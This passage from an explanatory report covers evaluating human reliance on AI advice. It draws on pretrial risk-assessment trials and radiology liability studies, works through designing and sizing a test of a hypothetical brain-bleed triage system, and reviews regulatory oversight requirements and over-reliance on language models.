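The scores estimate likelihood, but the recommendation also depends on how much risk the jurisdiction will tolerate, so two counties can make different recommendations from the same scores. A judge who departs from a recommendation may therefore accept the prediction and disagree only with the local policy.

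Field experiments can separate the recommendation's influence from what judges would have done anyway. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where staff gave the judge the PSA only if the case number was even. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, counts this as the first randomised field trial of how such assessments affect judges. Most other studies compared participants in a laboratory or used observational data from courts. Imai and colleagues have since analysed a larger trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties.

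The Dane County figures below come from 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The Utah figures come from the shares that Imai and colleagues published. Researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those where the judge did not see it.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
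|---|---|---|
| Dane County: release recommended, judge released | 85% | 89% |
| Dane County: cash bail recommended, judge imposed it | 43% | 52% |
| Utah: release recommended, judge released | 20% | 28% |
| Utah: release not recommended, judge imposed cash bail | 85% | 84% |

In Dane County, judges departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they had not seen it and 24% when they had. About seven in ten of these departures were more lenient than the PSA. In Utah, judges departed in about 58% of cases when they had not seen the recommendation and 52% when they had, and roughly nine in ten departures were harsher.

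The algorithm's strictness can't explain this reversal, because the PSA recommended something stricter than simple release in about 35% of cases in both places. Judges who had not seen the PSA imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in Dane County and 82% in Utah. Utah's judges decided from paper files without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer, whereas Dane County held a hearing. The lack of a hearing may have made Utah's judges more cautious, but local law, custom and the mix of cases could also explain the difference.

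Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in both places. In Dane County, judges agreed with the PSA's recommendation 76% of the time when they saw it and 70% of the time when they didn't. An evaluator who had only the cases with the PSA might overestimate how often judges obey it.

### Whether the departures were mistakes

These departures are hard to evaluate because of the *selective labels problem*. The court can see whether someone offends after being released, but if the judge requires bail, nobody can see what would have happened after an unconditional release.

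Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who went on to offend, or required bail from someone who would not have offended if released. They can't observe the second kind of error, but randomisation lets them compare the two groups. The share of people who would not offend if released should be the same in both, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it out. This leaves:

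change in error rate = change in share released who offended − change in share released who did not

Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, judges without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) release 700 people, of whom 140 offend and 560 do not. With the PSA they release 720, of whom 150 offend and 570 do not. Judges then mistakenly release 10 more people who offend and mistakenly detain 10 fewer who would not, so the error rate is unchanged. This calculation requires that a judge's seeing the PSA does not change how defendants behave, so the researchers assume that defendants do not know whether the judge received it.

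In the Dane County data, showing judges the PSA's recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. Always following the PSA would generally have been worse than leaving decisions to the judges, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who did not need it. Judges' lenient departures from the recommendation were therefore probably sensible on the whole, and a court that punished these departures could have raised compliance while making decisions worse.

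That conclusion treats a needless bail order and a release that leads to an offence as equally bad. Imai and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a risk score predicts what happens if the judge releases someone, but not whether bail would change it. Bail might prevent one person's offence, make no difference to another's and provoke an offence by a third. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have good reason to think bail would not help. The later framework therefore values each decision by comparing what would happen with and without bail. Standard risk scores are a special case of this framework.

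### When blame makes doubtful advice attractive

The selective labels problem also affects which judges the public blames. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public can see the mistake, but it can't tell a needless bail order from a necessary one. This gives judges a personal reason to be strict. This incentive fits the Utah results but not those from Dane County, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation.

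In medicine, liability may depend on how a clinician used the AI as well as on the final diagnosis. In a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist's responsibility in a case where an AI had flagged a scan. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after. If about half the jurors considered each version, the margin of error on this 22-point difference would be roughly 11 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Because mock jurors don't decide real claims, the percentages do not predict how often a radiologist would lose in court.

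The cost rule described earlier applies to blame as well as harm. A radiologist who cared only about avoiding blame would follow the AI's advice if its chance of being right was above a threshold. That threshold is the blame for wrongly accepting the advice divided by the sum of that blame and the blame for wrongly rejecting it.

Suppose that radiologists are blamed 75% of the time when they wrongly dismiss a flag and 25% of the time when they wrongly accept one. (The second figure is invented.) Following a flag then carries less risk of blame than dismissing it if the flag is more than 25% likely to be right. A radiologist who wants to minimize blame will therefore follow a flag that she thinks is only 30% likely to be right. If a documented first reading reduces the 75% to 53%, the threshold rises to 32% and she will reject the same flag.

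Following a doubtful flag can be right for the patient. If a missed bleed is three times as bad as a needless follow-up scan, .25 is also the right threshold for the patient. Blame does harm when the relative blame for the two errors differs from the relative medical harm. It can also reduce compliance, since a hospital that punished staff mainly for accepting wrong AI advice would encourage them to reject good advice.

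Reading every scan twice also has drawbacks. It takes time, and the clinical studies suggested that people who have already committed to a diagnosis may be less willing to accept a correct AI suggestion. The hospital usually decides whether there is time for two readings, so the radiologist may be blamed for a workflow that managers chose.

### Measuring the conditions around the operator

An evaluator can test these influences by changing one at a time. To test time pressure, the evaluator could add a time limit or a second task to randomly chosen cases, then compare how often people check and follow each stage. In the chemical-plant experiments, an extra task made people check far fewer alarms. The limits should resemble those of real shifts, including the worst ones the organisation permits.

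Requiring a reason for every override can reveal why people reject advice, but it also makes rejecting advice slower than accepting it. An evaluator should therefore compare three randomly assigned groups: one gives no reasons, one gives reasons only for overrides and one gives reasons for every decision. Suppose that, when they initially disagree with the AI, people in the first group accept 60% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, while those in the second accept 80% and 50%. The second group complies more but is no better at telling right advice from wrong. The third group shows whether giving reasons improves judgement when people must explain acceptances as well as overrides.

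The same design can test how blame affects compliance. The evaluator could tell participants that reviewers will examine only wrong overrides, only wrong acceptances, or both, and then measure how much each policy shifts their decisions. The experiment needs consequences that participants care about, such as a meeting with a supervisor, because an imaginary lawsuit may have little influence.

In real workplaces, each record of an alert and its response should also include:

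- how many people were on duty and how many were actually at their stations
- how many other cases or alerts the operator was handling
- which rule applied, and whether anyone had given a conflicting instruction
- whether each stage of the system was switched on

The last item is easy to overlook because a disabled stage produces no alerts. Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of 122,068 airline flights (0.6%) had TCAS in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, although technical faults could explain some cases. Compliance figures based on resolution advisories exclude these flights.

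An evaluator can't prove from logs alone that understaffing caused bad responses, because busy shifts may also bring harder cases. Comparing the same operator's responses to the same stage on busy and quiet shifts removes some of this difference. If an organisation is willing to vary who sees the advice, it can use the last digit of the case number to decide, as Dane County did. This takes almost no effort and gives much stronger evidence. The evaluator can then compare the advice's effect at different staffing levels, although something other than staffing may still explain any differences.

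## How to design and report an evaluation

Suppose a hospital is considering buying an AI system that looks for brain bleeds on emergency department CT scans. The system assigns each scan to one of three stages, and radiologists see this label in their list of waiting scans before they open the images. The hospital wants to know whether radiologists will use the labels correctly. The hospital and its figures are hypothetical, but the steps would be much the same for evaluating a system in a cockpit or control room.

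### Defining a correct response

For every 1,000 scans, the system produces these results:

| Stage | Scans | Bleeds | Share with a bleed | Intended response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm ("bleed likely") | 70 | 63 | 90% | Open within 5 minutes; report a bleed unless the images show a harmless cause |
| Caution ("possible bleed") | 150 | 30 | 20% | Open within 30 minutes; examine the marked area and decide from the images |
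| Silence (no label) | 780 | 7 | 0.9% | Read in the usual order, searching the whole scan |

Each label affects both when the radiologist reads the scan and what they report, and the evaluator should score timing and content separately. Correct timing depends only on the label, so a radiologist who opens an alarm scan within five minutes has responded correctly even if there is no bleed. The evaluator should compare the content of the report with the truth, because the radiologist can see the images and may be able to tell that an alarm is wrong.

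The hospital also has to decide how serious each error is. A second radiologist rereads every scan the next morning, so a missed bleed usually means a delay of several hours. Suppose the hospital considers this delay nine times as bad as calling out the surgical team needlessly. By the cost rule, a radiologist who has read the scan should report a bleed if they think its probability is above 10%, so they should reject an alarm only if they are at least 90% sure it is wrong.

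Some false alarms will look so convincing that even a careful radiologist should follow them. Before the test, a panel of specialists could review the false alarms and mark the ones that a careful radiologist could recognise from the images. The evaluator can then report results for the marked alarms separately, to avoid blaming radiologists for following the others.

Evaluators should write down all these definitions before the test begins. In its 2016 guidance on human-factors testing, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, similarly advises manufacturers to define successful performance of each task beforehand.

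### Radiologists alone, AI alone, and both together

The evaluator needs three sets of results. Here is one possible outcome per 1,000 scans, with a loss of nine for each missed bleed and one for each needless call-out. For the AI alone, both alarms and cautions count as reports of a bleed, because someone who has only the labels does best by acting on both.

| | Bleeds found (of 100) | Needless call-outs | Reports that were right | Loss |
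|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 85 | 25 | 96.0% | 160 |
| AI alone | 93 | 127 | 86.6% | 190 |
| Radiologists with AI | 81 | 13 | 96.8% | 184 |

With the AI, radiologists make 32 errors instead of 40, but they miss 19 bleeds instead of 15. Although their accuracy rises, they do worse by the hospital's own weighting of errors.

To get the unaided results, the evaluator can have each radiologist read the same scans with and without labels, several weeks apart. Half of the radiologists should start with the labels. Each radiologist should also read a few scans twice without labels, to show how often they change their minds even when no label influences them. The pathology study described earlier lacked this comparison.

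The labels appear before the radiologist opens a scan, so the main test should use the concurrent design. If radiologists had to give a diagnosis first, the test couldn't measure whether alarms speed up reading. The separate unaided reading gives a rough idea of which reports the AI changed. To get a better idea, the evaluator could run a smaller sequential test with different radiologists and calculate RAIR and RSR for each stage.

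### How many wrong alarms the test needs

One thing the hospital wants to know is how often radiologists follow wrong alarms. If the true rate is *r* and the evaluator wants a 95% margin of error of *e*, the number of wrong alarms needed is about

*n* = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *e*²

For a rate of 30% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × .21 / .01, or about 81 wrong alarms. Only one alarm in ten is wrong, so the evaluator needs about 810 alarms. The system gives 70 alarms per 1,000 scans, so that takes about 11,600 scans. A margin of 5 points would take four times as many.

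To shorten the session, the evaluator can leave out most of the silent scans, and alarms would still be right 90% of the time. But a session with 30 alarms, 40 cautions and 60 silent scans would contain about 36 bleeds in 130 scans, or 27%, compared with 10% at work. Radiologists who expect more bleeds may report more of them, with or without the AI.

A quicker method is to add wrong alarms. A session with 20 right and 20 wrong alarms is short enough to be manageable and gives participants many chances to follow bad advice. But this lowers the alarm's PPV from .9 to .5, and participants will notice. In Schuler's drone experiment, people whose alarms were mostly false soon learned to check them. So a test with many wrong alarms will probably understate how often radiologists follow wrong alarms at work, and may overstate how often they reject right ones. Telling participants the real PPV may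 not help much if what they see in the session contradicts it.

An evaluator can limit the problem by starting with a long block at the real PPV, adding the extra wrong alarms later, and reporting the two parts separately. Another option is to randomly assign people to a PPV of .9 or .5. If both groups follow wrong alarms equally often, the extra ones have probably done little harm, though the evaluator would need large groups to be confident of that.

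An evaluator who adds wrong alarms must reweight the results to match the share of wrong alarms at work. Suppose radiologists follow every right alarm and 30% of wrong ones. In the session with 20 of each, they handle 34 of 40 alarms correctly (85%). At work, with the same behaviour, they would handle about 68 of every 70 correctly (97%). It would be misleading to publish the 85% as a forecast, or to publish the 97% without stating that it assumes people behave the same at both PPVs.

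### Why 81 trials may not be enough

The formula applies only if the 81 decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person usually aren't. If four radiologists each see 20 wrong alarms, and two of them always follow alarms while the other two never do, the 80 decisions reveal only four people's habits. The extreme responders in the experiments by Manzey and colleagues were nearly that consistent.

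To allow for this, evaluators multiply the required number of decisions by

1 + (*k* − 1)ρ

where *k* is the number of wrong alarms each person sees and ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike one person's decisions are. It is 0 if knowing one of a person's decisions tells the evaluator nothing about the others, and 1 if each person always does the same thing. The table assumes a ρ of .2 and the same 10-point margin. A real evaluator would estimate ρ from a pilot study.

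| Wrong alarms per radiologist | Radiologists needed | Alarms each, PPV .9 | Alarms each, PPV .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 38 | 30 | 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 200 | 40 |
| 100 | 17 | 1,000 | 200 |

Recruiting more people helps much more than lengthening the sessions. If the hospital can find 38 radiologists, perhaps by working with other hospitals, each needs to see only 30 alarms at the real PPV. That design gives a good estimate of the average, but three wrong alarms per person are too few to show who follows them habitually. If identifying those who do matters more, 20 radiologists with 20 wrong alarms each would be better, despite the lower PPV.

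Scans vary too. If every radiologist sees the same 20 false alarms and several happen to be unusually misleading, recruiting more radiologists won't correct the result. The evaluator should give different radiologists different scans and use an analysis that treats both the radiologists and the scans as samples.

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and notes that some devices may need more. Fifteen is a sensible minimum for discovering problems, but too few to measure how common they are. If one user in ten would make a particular mistake, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. If one in fifty would, the chance is 26%. Even if none of the 15 makes the mistake, as many as 18% of users might still make it.

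### Training participants and running the test

Participants should get the training that the hospital will give its staff, and no more. The FDA warns that people in a test may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful, and that what they learn in training can fade. Testing radiologists on the afternoon of their training course would measure them at their best, so it would be fairer to wait a few weeks.

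Practice cases matter as much as instructions, so they should include false alarms and missed bleeds at about the rates radiologists will see at work. After the practice, the evaluator can find out who has misunderstood the labels by asking each person what percentage of scans at each stage contain a bleed.

The test should also include the interruptions of a real shift, such as phone calls and several alarms at once. The FDA recommends distractions and multitasking where they could affect how people use a device. It does not accept "thinking aloud" in a validation test, because people don't normally narrate their work. It also advises manufacturers against using their own employees as participants, except in rare cases.

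### How far the results carry over

In a simulation, the evaluator knows the truth about every scan and can show wrong alarms without endangering patients. But the radiologists know that someone is watching and that their mistakes can't harm a patient. A field study has real patients and real workload, but wrong alarms are rare and other things can change during the study, as the colonoscopy study showed. It makes sense to use the simulation to find dangerous responses and estimate how often they occur after a wrong alarm, then use the field study to find out whether radiologists keep using the system and respond as quickly as the simulation suggested.

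Students are useful for comparing versions of a display when the task needs no expertise. They can't stand in for radiologists, because they can't read scans well enough to recognise a wrong alarm and would have good reason to follow it. Recruiting professionals doesn't guarantee a realistic result either, because a radiologist asked to judge still frames or an invented disease can't use much of their professional knowledge.

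How long an evaluation should run depends on how people will use the system. The FDA gives a public defibrillator as an example of a device to test in a single session, because a second attempt would be irrelevant in practice. For devices that people use often and take time to learn, it accepts repeated use during the test. Radiologists would see several alarms a week for years, so one session can't show whether they will become complacent or start ignoring cautions. Three or four sessions over several months would be much more informative, even if each were shorter.

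### Setting a pass mark

Suppose the hospital's pass mark is that 95% of reports must be right. The radiologists with AI scored 96.8% and so pass easily. Dividing the same results by stage gives a different impression:

| Stage | Bleeds found without AI | Bleeds found with AI | Needless call-outs with AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 58 of 63 | 63 of 63 | 2 | 97% |
| Caution | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 10 | 83% |
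| Silence | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 1 | 99% |
| All | 85 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 13 | 97% |

The alarm works well, but radiologists miss half the bleeds in scans labelled "possible bleed", compared with a fifth when there is no label. Perhaps they take the phrase to mean "probably nothing". Average accuracy hides this because 78% of scans get no alarm or label, and nearly all of those have no bleed. Someone who never reported a bleed would be right 90% of the time.

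The hospital therefore needs a pass mark for each stage and each kind of error. For example, it could require that radiologists find at least as many bleeds at every stage with the AI as without it, and that they follow no more than 40% of recognisable wrong alarms. The evaluator should compare the 40% limit with the upper end of the margin of error, so that a small study is unlikely to pass by luck. With 81 independent decisions, an observed rate of 30% would just pass, because its margin of error reaches 40%, but a rate of 35% would fail.

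Each extra pass mark makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. A system with a 90% chance of meeting each of six independent marks has a 53% chance of meeting them all. Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a larger sample or by setting fewer marks, only for errors that would do serious harm.

The FDA instead says that a validation test should end with no remaining errors that could cause serious harm and that a design change could eliminate or reduce. A hospital couldn't apply this standard to each missed bleed, because it can't expect radiologists to find every one. But it could apply the standard to the pattern at the caution stage, where better wording might well help. A high overall average would not justify leaving the label unchanged.

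The published report should include the counts behind each table, how much individual radiologists differed, the base rate and PPVs in both the test and clinical practice, the weight given to each type of error, and every exclusion with its reason. Readers who think a missed bleed is 30 times as bad as a needless call-out can then recalculate the loss.

### Following up after purchase

Once the system is in use, the hospital should record each label, when the radiologist opened the scan, what they reported and what the second reader found the next morning. The second reader should not see the label, because it might lead both radiologists to make the same mistake. At 1,000 scans a month, the hospital will see about seven wrong alarms a month and will need nearly a year to collect 81 of them.

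Changes in the AI itself show up sooner. Suppose a new scanner doubled wrong alarms from seven in 70 to 14 in 70. The hospital could notice within a month, since chance alone would produce that many only about 1% of the time. It would then need to tell the radiologists, because the right response to an alarm may have changed. The hospital should also retest radiologists without the AI once or twice a year on stored scans, in case their unaided skill declines.

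### What regulators require

Official rules often require companies to design systems that people can oversee properly, which is a different duty from proving that people do oversee them properly.

The EU AI Act mainly imposes a design duty. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. For some biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain law-enforcement and border uses.

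The word "effectively" suggests that results matter, but the article does not specify any test with users. A page in the manual could make people aware of automation bias without reducing their over-reliance on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. This matters in the hospital example because the provider chooses the words "possible bleed", but the hospital decides how many radiologists are on duty.

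These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of products covered by EU safety legislation. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes its four levels of AI, which are based on how the AI shares work with people. At Level 0, AI processes information without contributing to decisions. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. A cockpit aid that only issued cautions and alarms would probably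 be at Level 1.

In its 2024 concept paper on Levels 1 and 2, EASA expects designers to indicate how confident the system is in its output and to reduce the likelihood of user errors caused by the design. It lists over-reliance as a likely source of error, reasoning that people will stop understanding the limits of systems that seldom fail. It also calls for rigorous testing with as broad a range of expected users as possible, and for recordings detailed enough to explain how the system and its users interacted. This comes closer to requiring proof, but EASA sets no acceptable rate of over-reliance and states that the paper is not definitive guidance. EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025 and a third issue of the concept paper in June 2026. Its September conference paper still described both as proposals.

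The FDA comes closest to asking for proof, although its 2016 guidance is not binding. Test participants should represent the intended users and use the final version of the device to perform every critical task, meaning any task where an error could cause serious harm. Rare but dangerous situations deserve particular attention. Such a test might well show that radiologists miss bleeds at the caution stage, but without also testing radiologists unaided, the manufacturer wouldn't know that the label had made their performance worse.

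Manufacturers don't always have to submit such a test. According to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, guidance from May 2026 lets them weigh how complex the device is to use, its history of use and whether existing safeguards are adequate. For some modified devices, they can submit a reasoned argument with objective evidence instead of new testing. Lenz still expects FDA reviewers to ask for test results in many cases.

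### When the advice is a conversation

The hospital's AI gives one of three labels, and a radiologist either reports a bleed or doesn't. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures don't work for large language models. A person may exchange dozens of messages with a model and adopt its framing of a problem without following any recommendation. For personal advice, there may be no right answer to compare the decision with. The group, which includes staff of OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wants measuring and reducing over-reliance to be central to how these models are researched and released.

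They suggest measuring how much of the model's output people use, and collecting other evidence, such as whether people open the sources it cites. The offloading score described earlier is one attempt to measure reliance over a whole task. They also propose judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted. On this view, someone over-relies if they rely on the model and don't succeed, and under-relies if they fail without the model and could have succeeded only by relying on it.

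The two definitions aren't symmetrical. A job applicant who uses a model to write a good letter and loses to a stronger candidate would count as over-reliant, even though no other letter would have got them the job. The definition of over-reliance could fix this by requiring that the person would have succeeded if they had relied less, but the evaluator would then need a comparison group with no model or a less helpful one.

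Ibrahim and colleagues consider the objection that there is little evidence of widespread over-reliance. They reply that this is partly because valid measures are lacking. That is a good reason to measure over-reliance, but it can't show that the problem is common. They also consider the objection that over-reliance will matter less as models improve, and answer that the remaining errors will be harder to spot and that legal and social reasons for human oversight will remain. Over-reliance also becomes harder to measure as models improve, because an evaluator has to collect more answers to get the number of wrong ones that the sample-size formula requires. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, an evaluator who needs 81 wrong answers has to collect about 8,100.
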